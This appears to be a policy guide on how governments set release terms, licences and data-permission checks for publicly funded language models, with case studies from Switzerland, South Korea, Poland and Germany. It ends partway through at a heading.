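# Publicly Funded AI Models: Choosing the Release Terms and Deciding Who Benefits

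## Publicly funded models and the ways they can be released

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on trillions of words. Private companies make most of the famous ones, but governments have begun to pay for others, usually to serve their own languages and institutions. A publicly funded model is an AI model whose training a government paid for, wholly or largely, through grants, time on public computers or the budget of a public institution. Somebody then has to decide who may have the model and what they may do with it.

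*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for officials, uses "government" to include ministries and agencies, state-backed research bodies such as AI Singapore, and partnerships with private firms in which the state has enough leverage to put national aims first. Private partners have their own commercial interests, and the state's share of the cost can be hard to work out. For example, the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) from LG AI Research, the laboratory of the Korean conglomerate LG, credits a government programme with resources such as GPUs (the chips on which developers train models) and a public agency with some of the Korean data. It does not give the value of this help in won.

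### Why governments pay

Language is the most common reason governments fund their own models. Singapore's government funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Burmese, Lao and Khmer, which many global models handle badly. Some of these languages had no good tests, so the developers had to write them. Commercial models mostly use Brazilian Portuguese, and The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* presents Portugal's new model as a remedy.

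Governments also worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Lu and colleagues point out that a vendor abroad can raise its prices, alter the model or suspend the service without warning. A ministry that has built its services on that vendor has little recourse. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey of national strategies for Ukrainian readers, found the same worry, along with more practical concerns about staffing. Sweden developed its GPT-SW3 model partly because it expects its ageing population to leave public offices short of people for text-heavy work. A Swedish hospital group has tested the model on summarising medical records.

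The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) reports that the canton of Ticino already uses Apertus, the Swiss public model, to translate sensitive government documents in-house, and that researchers at the university EPFL have built medical models on it. Both uses require a copy of the model.

One objection to publicly funded models is that few people may want to use them. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 industry estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 88% of the market for business access to language models, and they warn that low usage would limit the value of the investment. Release terms can't fix a weak model, but they can keep a decent one from being used if companies have to ask permission before trying it in a product.

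### Who has a say

The funder can attach conditions to its money, and the developer usually chooses the licence within those conditions. Two other parties may have limited the options before the funder or developer decides anything.

Publishers, archives, public agencies and people whose personal details appear in web pages all have a stake in publicly funded models, because their data may be used for training. The Apertus developers try to respect opt-outs from AI training, even retroactively.

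The maker of a base model, an existing model that a project trains further instead of starting from nothing, can also set terms. Using a base model saves a great deal of computing. According to figures that Lu and colleagues compiled, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours to train, while a SEA-LION model of the same size, which its developers adapted from Meta's Llama, took about 76,000. The chips differed, so the ratio of roughly eighty to one is only a guide. The drawback is that Meta had already set terms for Llama. Lu and colleagues add that most supposedly open-source base models come as weights alone, so a government that adapts one may never learn exactly what went into it.

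### Weights, data, code and the licence

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, training data and training code. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour. The training data is the text, images or audio the model learned from, and the training code is the software that filtered the data and ran the training. Checking what the model learned from, or rebuilding it, also requires the data and the code.

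A licence is a permission with conditions. Software licences rest on copyright law, which forbids copying without the author's consent. The licence gives that consent, and anyone who breaks its conditions infringes the copyright, whether or not they signed anything.

It is not settled in law whether copyright protects a model's weights. Copyright generally protects human creative expression, but an optimisation program, not a person, chooses the individual numbers in a set of weights. A developer can argue that people chose the data, the design and the settings, and that these choices shaped the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, therefore allows that weights may be "free by their nature" or may need a licence or another legal instrument.

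If copyright does not cover weights, the licence has to work as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who gets the file from a friend may not have agreed to anything. In that case, there is a practical reason for the "Agree" button on the download page for *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative's latest Apertus model. Users must click it and share an email address and username before they get the files.

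### Two questions under four names

People tend to sort these releases into permissive, weights-only, non-commercial and hosted-only. "Weights-only" and "hosted-only" describe what the public receives, while "permissive" and "non-commercial" describe what the public may do with it. A release can therefore be both weights-only and permissive.

One way releases differ is in what the developer shares. In a hosted-only (or API-only) release, people use the model through a website or a programming interface (API) and never receive the weights. In a weights-only release, the developer publishes the weights, under any licence, but not the training data and the full training code. A fully open release includes the weights, the training data and the training code.

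What recipients may do depends on the terms:

- A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows any use, change and resale on light conditions such as attribution.
- A use-restricted licence allows commercial use but forbids named purposes.
- A non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC 4.0, allows research and private use but not commercial use.
- A controlled licence limits the weights to registered licensees who have signed an agreement, so it answers both questions together.

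A developer may add an acceptable use policy to a model's license. This is a separate document that lists forbidden uses and user duties. Apertus 1.5 has one in addition to its Apache 2.0 license.

South Korea's science ministry backed four teams in a single programme to build national models, and the teams released them under three different licences. By 31 July 2026 all four had posted their second-round weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) compares the terms. LG and SK Telecom used Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Upstage wrote its own licence, which also permits commercial use but requires anyone who distributes a derived model to put "Solar" at the front of its name and display "Built with Solar". Motif Technologies allowed only personal, educational and non-commercial research use, and required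 prior written permission for anything commercial.

LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has a permissive licence, but it is a weights-only release. In August 2026, LG's Hugging Face collection, *K-EXAONE-2.0*, held a technical report and four versions of the weights, but no training data. The model's own page, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, has instructions for running the model but no code for training it. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) accurately call the model "open-weight" in *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*.

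Describing data is also different from publishing it. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (SK Telecom, 2026) gives the planned training mixture as percentages by language and type of content. That is more than many developers disclose, and it helps readers judge the balance of the data. But percentages alone do not show whether a particular newspaper or medical forum was included.

Apertus is open both in what has been released and in what its licence permits. When the first version came out in September 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry, in a public database that checks each component of a release, recorded published data for both the original training and the fine-tuning, weights from many stages, and several repositories of training code. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that partners the project, announced that the permissive licence covered commercial use. An auditor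 should note the date of any such check, because the available components can change after release. When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, the developers called it fully open, but the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from partway through training) were still to come "in the coming weeks". By November the project's website, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, described the data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible.

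A hosted release can also give users wide permission. In November 2026, LG opened an API for K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its state-backed model. According to *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026), companies and researchers with a key may build services on it free of charge. But they don't have a copy of the model, so their services stop if LG switches the API off.

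### What "open source AI" means

Press reports call nearly all of these models open source, but the Open Source Initiative has a stricter test, for which it had to write a new definition. Its older definition requires a program's source code, as the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that when work on the AI version began, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for an AI system.

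Under the resulting definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a full description of the training data that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover the data's origin, selection and filtering, and list where to get whatever is publicly available or for sale. The developer doesn't have to supply the data itself, because some data cannot lawfully be shared.

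That makes the test looser than a fully open release in one respect and much stricter than a weights-only release in every other. A hospital model trained on confidential records could pass with a thorough description of them. Motif's model fails because it cannot be used freely for any purpose. K-EXAONE 2.0 meets that condition, but its files on Hugging Face do not include the training code that the definition requires. The weights must be released under terms that the Initiative approves, though these need not be a licence. InfoQ (2024) linked this flexibility to unsettled copyright questions about data and parameters.

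### Projects as of late 2026

The table shows how far funders and developers have diverged. A dash means that the row's source does not give the figure or licence.

| Project | Public funder or backer | Public money | What users receive | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Public universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, with CSCS | Public computing time; about 6 million GPU hours for the first 70B model | Weights, data, training recipes | Apache 2.0 plus acceptable use policy | Swiss AI Initiative; Lu and colleagues |
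| Amália (Portugal) | Recovery and Resilience Plan | €5.5 million initially | Weights, data, code | "Open licence", not named | The Next Web |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Singapore government | – | Adapted versions of Llama and Gemma | – | Lu and colleagues |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | In kind, such as GPUs | Weights | Apache 2.0 | LG AI Research |
| K-EXAONE 2.5 (South Korea) | Builds on the ministry-backed model | – | API access | Free of charge with a key | 황 |
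| A.X K2 (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | – | Weights | Apache 2.0 | 서 |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | – | Weights | Solar licence: commercial use with naming duties | 서 |
| Motif 3 Beta (South Korea) | Ministry of Science and ICT | – | Weights | Non-commercial; written permission for business use | 서 |

Amália's developers started from EuroLLM-9B, a European base model, which helps explain the modest budget. The figures in the public money column are the weakest, because several states contribute computing time without publishing its price.

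The table leaves out Poland's PLLuM, the Dutch GPT-NL, Germany's Teuken, the Norwegian National Library's models, India's Sarvam and the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates because their release terms for late 2026 are unconfirmed. Older terms are not a reliable indication of current ones. For example, LG released the first K-EXAONE under its own licence, then released the second under Apache 2.0 about seven months later. Brazil had dedicated $200 million to a national language model by January 2025, according to Bondarenko and colleagues, but the budget does not indicate the release terms.

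### Four effects of the choice

Four practical effects follow from the choice of terms, and they don't all pull the same way.

The release terms affect who can adapt a model to behave safely in a particular setting. The usual method is safety fine-tuning, which is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer sensitive ones with care. A health service that has the weights can do this itself, in its own language, while users of a hosted model mostly depend on the operator to do it.

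How well outsiders can inspect a model depends mainly on what the developer releases. They can send prompts to a hosted model and examine published weights, but they need the training data to trace a strange answer back to its source. Portugal plans to use its Amália model in citizen services and in decision support for its navy, and The Next Web interprets the open release partly as a way for the state to keep its ability to audit the model. By contrast, Lu and colleagues argue that publishing the training data gives away whatever advantage a country's model had.

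The licence matters more for local businesses. *Bajour*, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines to prepare local political news, and its team built a search tool for years of cantonal parliament transcripts. A small firm would need written permission from Motif to do the same with Motif's weights.

Misuse is easier to control when the weights are not released. The operator of a hosted model can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and a fraudster can remove the model's refusals with the same fine-tuning methods a hospital might use to add them. A licence may forbid this, but the developer can enforce it only after finding out who did it.

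## Setting the release terms when the money is awarded

A funder has the most power over a model's release terms before it signs the funding agreement. At that point several developers usually want the money, and the funder can turn away any applicant who refuses the licence it wants. Once a developer has the money and the weights, the funder can insist only on what the agreement contains.

A developer can loosen its terms later, as LG did between its first and second K-EXAONE models. Tightening them is much harder, because people who downloaded a model under Apache 2.0 keep the rights the licence gave them. A funder therefore has to settle any restrictions before the first release. If it wants the model to be open, it has to settle that before the award.

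Paying in stages lets a funder keep some of its power over the terms. South Korea's science ministry lends GPUs to most of its national model teams and drops teams after each evaluation, so it can attach new conditions to the next round. A funder that pays the full grant at the start can't add conditions this way.

### What the agreement has to settle

- Which licence covers the weights, and which covers any code and data? The agreement should name the licence and its version, because "open" is not a licence.
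- What must the developer publish? A developer can claim to have released a model after posting only its weights. A funder that also wants training code, data or intermediate checkpoints has to list them.
- What is the deadline? A promise like the Apertus team's, to publish the rest "in the coming weeks", is fine as a courtesy to users, but a funder could not enforce it.
- Which later versions do the terms cover? Developers keep training their models after the first release, sometimes with their own money.
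- Who owns the model? The state can leave ownership with the developer and take a right to use the model, or it can own part of the model or of the company. The same agreement should record any return to the public, a question that also arises in the IndiaAI Mission's support for the start-up Sarvam.
- What happens if someone buys the developer, or it splits up or closes?

### South Korea gives credit for openness

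South Korea launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The aim was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. That August, the science ministry chose five consortia from ten applicants. Together they were to receive 200 billion won in support, including data and GPUs, as The Korea Times (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

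The ministry judged applicants on their technical ability, objectives, strategy and expected impact. The criteria did not include a particular licence, but Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry thought highly of the teams' proposed open-source policies, which would let other companies use the models commercially.

Giving credit this way has an advantage over a fixed rule because applicants compete to offer more. But a promise in a proposal binds the developer only if the funder copies it into the agreement. The phrase "use commercially" can also mean several things.

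LG's licence for the first K-EXAONE shows how much room the phrase leaves. Companies could use and modify the model commercially, but they needed a separate agreement with LG to distribute it, sublicense it or make it available to third parties commercially. The same applied to anything they derived from it. A bank could run K-EXAONE in its own call centre, but a software firm that adapted the model for banks had to negotiate with LG before selling the result.

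The licence also required anyone who passed on a derived model to start its name with "K-EXAONE". Users could not reverse engineer the model, break the law with it, or use it to spread misleading information or cause financial or emotional harm. If a user broke any term, LG could end the licence without notice, and the user then had to destroy every copy and prove it in writing. Disputes went to a single arbitrator in Seoul, with proceedings in Korean.

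This was still a large change from LG's earlier practice. An older EXAONE licence, held in the public licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, forbade commercial use of the model, its derivatives and its output. It also barred licensees from using any of these to build models that competed with LG's.

LG dropped its own terms on 31 July 2026, when it released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0. LG AI Research said in its announcement that the change would promote openness and adoption, and did not mention any instruction from the ministry. The software firm no longer has to ask for permission, but a funder that wanted this result from the start would have done better to require it in 2025 than to wait for the developer to change its mind.

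### "From scratch" and the loss of Naver Cloud

The ministry's first evaluation, in January 2026, covered teams' rights to the materials they built with as well as the rights they could pass on to users. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, a team had to train its model from scratch, with its own architecture and data. The model had to be free of outside licensing constraints, and the team had to obey the licences of any open-source tools it used.

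The demand for freedom from outside constraints matters for release because a developer that has built on someone else's model may not be able to choose its own licence. The checks on base models cover how licence terms pass from one model to the next.

The ministry eliminated two consortia, led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had used existing open-source encoders, the components that turn video and audio into numbers that a language model can process. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) quotes the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, who accepted that the open-source parts had no licensing issues. He objected that Naver had kept the existing weights instead of clearing them and retraining the encoders on data it had secured itself.

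Naver answered that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed parts were a minor share of the project. The ministry did not consider this explanation because it came after the evaluation had begun. Ryu said the project's guidelines contained examples and that, as far as he knew, Naver had not asked about the encoders beforehand.

Naver could have asked about the rule. But Ryu also said that the ministry would consult academics and companies and write more detailed guidelines on "from scratch" for the second round, possibly with graded scoring. That suggests the rule needed more detail before the first elimination. With a test such as "every weight in every component must start from random values", Naver would have known whether its model qualified before it spent any money.

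### What the ministry scored

In August 2026 the ministry evaluated LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and Motif Technologies, a start-up that had failed in the original selection and joined later to fill a vacant place. Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25. The ministry published the full scores only after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). The table shows those scores beside each team's release terms at the time.

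| Team | Licence | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Apache 2.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Own licence; commercial use with naming duties | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG | Apache 2.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | Non-commercial | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark results. Its largest deficit was in the user ratings, and the scores do not support the conclusion that it was eliminated because of its non-commercial licence. The ratings came from 49 specialist users and 185 members of the public, who judged how usable and effective the models were, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

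The licence could have counted in the expert review. The review gave 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact and contribution plans (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). A licence that keeps companies out affects wider impact. But the ministry published only one expert score per team, so outsiders can't tell how much the licence counted.

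In 2025 the ministry praised five teams for promising to allow commercial use of their models. Motif joined later, for the second round, and in 2026 released its model for non-commercial use only. A minimum licence condition for every participant would have covered Motif from the day it joined.

The evaluation also showed how far the project was from its performance target. Motif's model, the best of the four, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one figure. The leading model at the time, from Anthropic's Claude Opus line, scored 63, which put the 95% target at about 60. Targets like this one rise whenever a foreign laboratory releases a better model, so a team can work well and still miss them. A developer can control whether it meets a release duty, and an auditor can check by opening the download page.

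The third round had no result by mid-October 2026. The ministry expected to name two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). In early October, a ministry official said it was still working out the criteria with the companies (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry therefore had time to attach a release condition to whatever support the finalists receive next.

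### When the state buys shares

South Korea is also about to make a much larger award on different terms. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a separate programme for frontier models (those close to the best in the world). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money with private investment.

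The ministry first considered giving this work to the two finalists of the existing project. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that support on this scale, more than 10,000 GPUs compared with about 1,000 per company before, would have invited charges of favouritism. According to *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026), the government therefore decided to hold a new open call and take equity instead of giving a grant.

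Owning shares in the company does not by itself entitle the state to publish the model's weights. It may even make the state less willing to, because shareholders gain when the company charges for access, even if a ministry wants the weights to be free to use so that local firms can build on the model. The private investors who match the public money will probably side with the company. At the parliamentary hearing, an opposition member put their expected contribution at 11 trillion won, about twice the state's.

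The release terms should be in the text of the call, where investors can read them before they commit. 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, reported that the ministry would open the call as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and choose the recipients around February. In October the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special company or admit foreign investors. Ryu said that the new model should come close to China's best open models, but he was describing how capable it should be, and only a release condition would make it open.

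### European and American awards

European funders face the same choice, with less agreement on what "open source AI" means. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026), a co-founder of the Mozilla project, which makes the Firefox browser, argues that the European Union should not wait for a settled definition. Baker would require any project seeking public funding to meet at least the Open Source Initiative's definition, and would give more money and computing time to projects that publish more.

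Two existing schemes could measure how much a developer releases. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into tiers by what their developers publish. The Digital Public Goods Alliance requires all the data used in a system to be available before it recognizes the system as a digital public good.

The strength of Baker's proposal is that applicants and auditors can look up the minimum. Some critics consider the Initiative's definition too weak because it doesn't require the data itself, while others think a stricter rule would exclude nearly every model because of copyright and privacy law. Extra funding for greater openness is a reasonable answer to both groups. But a funder that adopts this minimum gives up use-restricted, non-commercial and controlled licences, even for a model with obvious potential for misuse.

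The European Commission set a looser condition for its Large AI Grand Challenge. In 2024 it gave four start-ups prize money and time on public supercomputers. In return it expected each winner either to release its model under an open source licence for non-commercial use or to publish its research findings. A licence limited to non-commercial use doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on commercial use. The second option let a winner keep its weights private.

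The United States National Science Foundation secured openness largely through its choice of recipient. In August 2025 it committed $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build fully open models for science. Ai2 is a non-profit that already published the data and code of its language models, so the award paid it to continue doing so. This works as long as the recipient's leadership and finances stay the same. An auditor would still need to read the award's conditions, because a press announcement does not oblige Ai2 to publish anything.

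### Undefined words and uncovered versions

"Open source" has at least three meanings that a European applicant could defend. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models are exempt from some documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They need not publish training code or data. The Open Source Initiative also requires the code and a detailed description of the data, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance requires the data itself. If a funding call asks only for an "open source model", a developer can choose the least demanding of the three and still comply.

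Users may already depend on a model when its developer releases a later version on more restrictive terms. LG published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0 but offered the improved version 2.5 only through an API, so a company that wants the better model has to send its data to LG's servers.

LG may have good reasons for not publishing the newer weights, and it may publish them later. An agreement that covered only "the model", without defining it, would leave the funder arguing about whether 2.5 was a new model or the same one with more training. A developer that improves a public model entirely with its own money has a fair claim to the improvement, so the agreement should limit the release terms to a set period or to versions made with public resources.

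### If the developer changes hands

Baker recommends that publicly funded assets remain for public benefit "despite any acquisition or restructuring", and cites the database MySQL as a warning. Its makers released it as open source and sold separate licences to companies that wanted it in proprietary products. They later sold the firm to a larger company, which Oracle then bought. The founders worried about Oracle's direction, so they continued the open code as MariaDB under a separate foundation. A company built on MariaDB later struggled and was bought by a private equity firm, but the foundation still maintains the code.

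The founders could do this because the licence let them copy and develop the code, and because they knew how it worked. A buyer of an AI developer can't withdraw weights that are already public under a permissive licence either, but it can stop publishing new versions, close the hosted service and keep back any unreleased training code or data. Outsiders with only the weights would find it hard to continue the project as MariaDB's founders did, because they couldn't retrain the model from scratch.

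Hosted-only models are the most at risk if the company closes or is sold, because nobody outside it has a copy. A funder might ask the developer to deposit the weights with a public archive, which would release or run them if the service closed. A stronger safeguard is to place the model with an organisation that nobody can buy, such as a foundation. Mozilla's foundation wholly owns its operating companies, which have historically refused outside investment.

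Either safeguard may lower the price investors will pay for the developer. This could put off some bidders in a programme that depends on matching private money, such as South Korea's new one. The funder should find out whether it does while it can still choose among applicants.

### A model clause

The clause below leaves the choice of licence to a schedule (a list attached to the agreement), so it can be used for a permissive or a non-commercial release. The periods and percentages are examples, and a lawyer would have to adapt the clause to local law.

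> (1) "The model" means the weights the developer trains with this funding, and every later version it trains from them within three years of the last payment. (2) The developer will publish each item in the schedule under the licence and version named there, without adding conditions. (3) It will do so within 60 days of finishing each version of the model, and before it sells access to that version. (4) On the same day it will deposit a complete copy of those items with the public archive named in the schedule. If the developer fails to publish an item, the archive may publish it under the same licence. (5) The developer owns the model. The funder and other public bodies may run, copy and change it for their own work, permanently and without charge. (6) These duties bind anyone who takes over the developer or the model. The developer will give the funder 60 days' notice of any sale. (7)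 The funder will hold back one fifth of the money until it has checked the published files against the schedule.

For a hosted-only release, the schedule would state who gets access, at what price and for how long, and the archive would keep its copy private unless the service closed. For a fully open release, the funder would list the training code and the data as separate items, with a written description of any data the developer cannot legally share.

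Developers will probably resist the first point most, because it covers versions they may have paid for themselves. A funder could shorten the period, or limit the duty to versions trained with public computing time, data or money. Without the duty, a developer could publish one early version and keep every better one private.

The clause leaves the model's architecture and training method to the developer. Baker argues from long experience at Mozilla that people who aren't building a technology rarely make good technical decisions about it. South Korea's ministry did the opposite with its "from scratch" rule, because it was also paying to build the skill at home. A funder with that aim should define the technical test in the agreement as precisely as the licence.

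## Checking which licences the data and the base model allow

A developer can only pass on rights that it has. If a funding agreement promises Apache 2.0 but part of the training text, such as a newspaper archive, came with a ban on commercial use, the developer has to break its promise either to the funder or to the owner of the text. Finding the conflict before training is much cheaper, because removing the archive from a finished model generally means training the model again.

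### The check, step by step

The check starts with a list of everything used to produce the weights, including the raw text for pretraining (the long first stage of training), the much smaller sets of sample questions and answers for fine-tuning, any training text that another AI model wrote, and the base model.

1. List each item with its source, its size and the date the team obtained it.
2. Write down the permission each item rests on. It may be out of copyright, or the team may have an open licence, a signed agreement or a legal exception. "It was on the web" is not a permission.
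3. Note whether the permission covers training, releasing the trained model, commercial use by strangers, and publishing the text itself. An owner can grant any of these without the others.
4. Decide which conditions reach the finished model. A base model's licence nearly always does, because the new weights start as a copy of the old ones. A condition on a text may not.
5. For each thing a user might want to do, apply the strictest condition that reaches the model. If one source bars commercial use and another requires a particular name, the release has to follow both.
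6. Find out what happens if the permission ends.

A team that doesn't like the result can drop the source, pay for a wider permission or publish two versions of the model.

The fourth step causes the most argument. Dutch Wikipedia, for example, has a "share-alike" licence, which requires people who adapt the text to share the result on the same terms. The developers of the Dutch public model GPT-NL left Wikipedia out because they thought the licence might force them to release the model as open source. Paul Keller, in Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), calls that assumption almost certainly wrong, because the share-alike condition doesn't apply to a model's weights. If Keller is right, the project excluded a large body of good Dutch text unnecessarily.

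### What EU law allows without asking

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large amounts of material. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs from mining, so lawmakers evidently expected the exceptions to matter for AI training.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and the owners cannot opt out. Article 4 applies to everyone, including companies, and to any purpose, but owners can opt out, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. The Polish publisher Ringier Axel Springer has a notice that forbids mining its sites to train AI without its written consent.

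A university can therefore train a research model on text that a company would have to leave out. But if the university publishes that model under a licence that allows companies to build products with it, a publisher that had opted out could argue that the university was copying for industry as well as for research, so Article 3 did not apply.

Article 3 also covers only making copies, not distributing them. If a model can reproduce a newspaper article, publishing its weights might amount to distributing the article. The National Library of Norway accepts in its *FAQ on the model license* (2026) that language models can reproduce training text, especially when someone tries to extract it, and that this raises the question of whether protected text remains inside the model.

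Lawyers disagree about both points. The table gives a cautious reading.

| Permission | Release it supports |
|---|---|
| No copyright, or copyright has expired | Any licence |
| Open licence, such as CC BY | Usually any licence, with attribution; check each source |
| Licence for non-commercial use | Non-commercial |
| EU research exception | Research use; commercial release is doubtful |
| EU general exception | Commercial release, without the text of owners who opted out |
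| Signed agreement | Whatever the agreement allows |
| Base model's licence | The base model's terms, plus any the developer adds |

### Why Poland published two lines of models

Six Polish research institutions built the PLLuM models with a 14.5 million złoty grant from the digital ministry. The grant was for an open model that would help both business and the state. But most of the text the institutions gathered was cleared only for research.

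CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM-12B-chat-2412*, the Hugging Face page for one of the models, reports that the team had about 150 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of Polish text after cleaning, and could use 28 billion of them, or 19%, in open models for commercial use. The team therefore trained some models on the permitted text and released them for commercial use. It trained others on all the text and released them under CC BY-NC 4.0, a non-commercial licence. These have "nc" in their names.

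*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the models, gives the legal analysis behind this split. Polish law let the team use published works for research without asking permission. The team could copy short works whole but only fragments of longer ones, had to keep the work within a closed circle of identified researchers, and could not seek commercial gain. The law does not define a short work or a fragment, so 10% or 90% of a book might count as a fragment, whereas German law sets a limit of 15%.

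The lawyers found no such exception for an open model. The team could use laws, official documents and other material without copyright, works whose copyright had expired, openly licensed text after checking each licence, and text covered by a signed agreement. Anything it had used under the research exception needed new permission before it could go into an open model. The team asked more than 50 publishers, associations and institutions for text.

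This analysis reflects Polish law in early 2024, before Poland had adopted the EU exceptions. A draft law that February would have barred developers of generative AI from using the mining exception. The government dropped the ban before parliament passed the law in July 2024, but by then the team had started pretraining. A Polish project starting now might be able to use much more text under the general exception.

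The non-commercial models are less safe than their licence makes them seem. The lawyers described research by a closed group, but anyone can download these models. The consortium argues that it publishes patterns and correlations, which copyright doesn't protect, not the works themselves. That argument holds only as long as the models don't reproduce the works. The non-commercial licence limits the harm to publishers, but it doesn't give the team any permission it lacked.

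The figures need checking too. Kocoń and colleagues count 139.9 billion Polish tokens in the research corpus and 5.0 billion in the part cleared for open models, which is less than 4%. They call the categories provisional and don't explain why the figure on Hugging Face is 28 billion. An auditor should ask which texts went into each published model, because a total that differs between documents can't prove that a licence is sound.

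#### What the extra text was worth

The consortium compared its models on 59 Polish tasks. The larger non-commercial chat model, PLLuM-8x7B-nc, scored 0.664, and its open counterpart scored 0.642, about 3% lower. Among the 12-billion-parameter models tuned to follow instructions, the non-commercial version scored 0.659 and the open version scored 0.656, less than half a percent lower.

By comparison, Mistral's instruction-tuned version of the base model for the 12-billion-parameter models scored 0.403. Adapting the base model with cleared Polish text and Polish instructions raised the score by 0.253 points, and the uncleared text added another 0.003. The consortium designed the test and wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so 0.253 probably overstates the benefit of the adaptation. Even so, a funder that wants local companies to use a model would have little reason to give up commercial use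 for a gain of 0.003.

One entry in the paper's list of fine-tuned models complicates the larger comparison. It gives the non-commercial base model as the starting point for PLLuM-8x7B-instruct, which was released under Apache 2.0. Elsewhere the paper traces the instruct model to Mixtral, an Apache 2.0 model from the French company Mistral. The entry may well be a slip, since it also has question marks in place of the training settings. If it is correct, an Apache 2.0 model contains what the non-commercial model learned from uncleared text. The list in step 1 should therefore record the exact file that each training run started from.

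The next generation, from December 2025, used far less text than the full research corpus. *PLLuM*, a page by HIVE AI, the alliance that took over development, gives the size of the cleaned corpus as "~6.7B whitespace", presumably words separated by spaces. Kocoń and colleagues measured between 2.2 and 4.3 tokens per Polish word, depending on the model, so the corpus is perhaps 15 to 29 billion tokens, including English text. The developers attribute the smaller size to rigorous cleaning and do not give a legal reason. They also increased the number of hand-written instructions, which don't depend on a publisher's consent, from about 40,000 to about 70,000.

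### Small datasets can decide the licence

Germany's Teuken-7B also came out in two versions, in November 2024, but the cause was the fine-tuning data. Some of the datasets the OpenGPT-X consortium used to teach the model to follow instructions had licences that excluded commercial use. The consortium left those datasets out of the Apache 2.0 version and kept them in a research-only version, which scored one to two percent better in its own tests.

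Fine-tuning data is easy to overlook because there is so little of it. PLLuM's instruction set held roughly 28 million tokens, about a five-thousandth of its Polish research corpus. A single non-commercial dataset in the instruction set could have ruled out a commercial licence for the whole model. The PLLuM team used public instruction datasets only if they had a permissive licence.

Developers also use other AI models to write training examples, and some of those models' licences also apply to models trained on the output. Under the National Library of Norway's *NB-License* (2026), a model trained on text from a model it covers to perform similarly counts as a derivative, and its maker must pass on the restrictions. HIVE AI avoided this problem by generating its 45,000 synthetic examples with permissively licensed models, such as Mixtral and DeepSeek V3.

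### Norway's press agreement came with a licence attached

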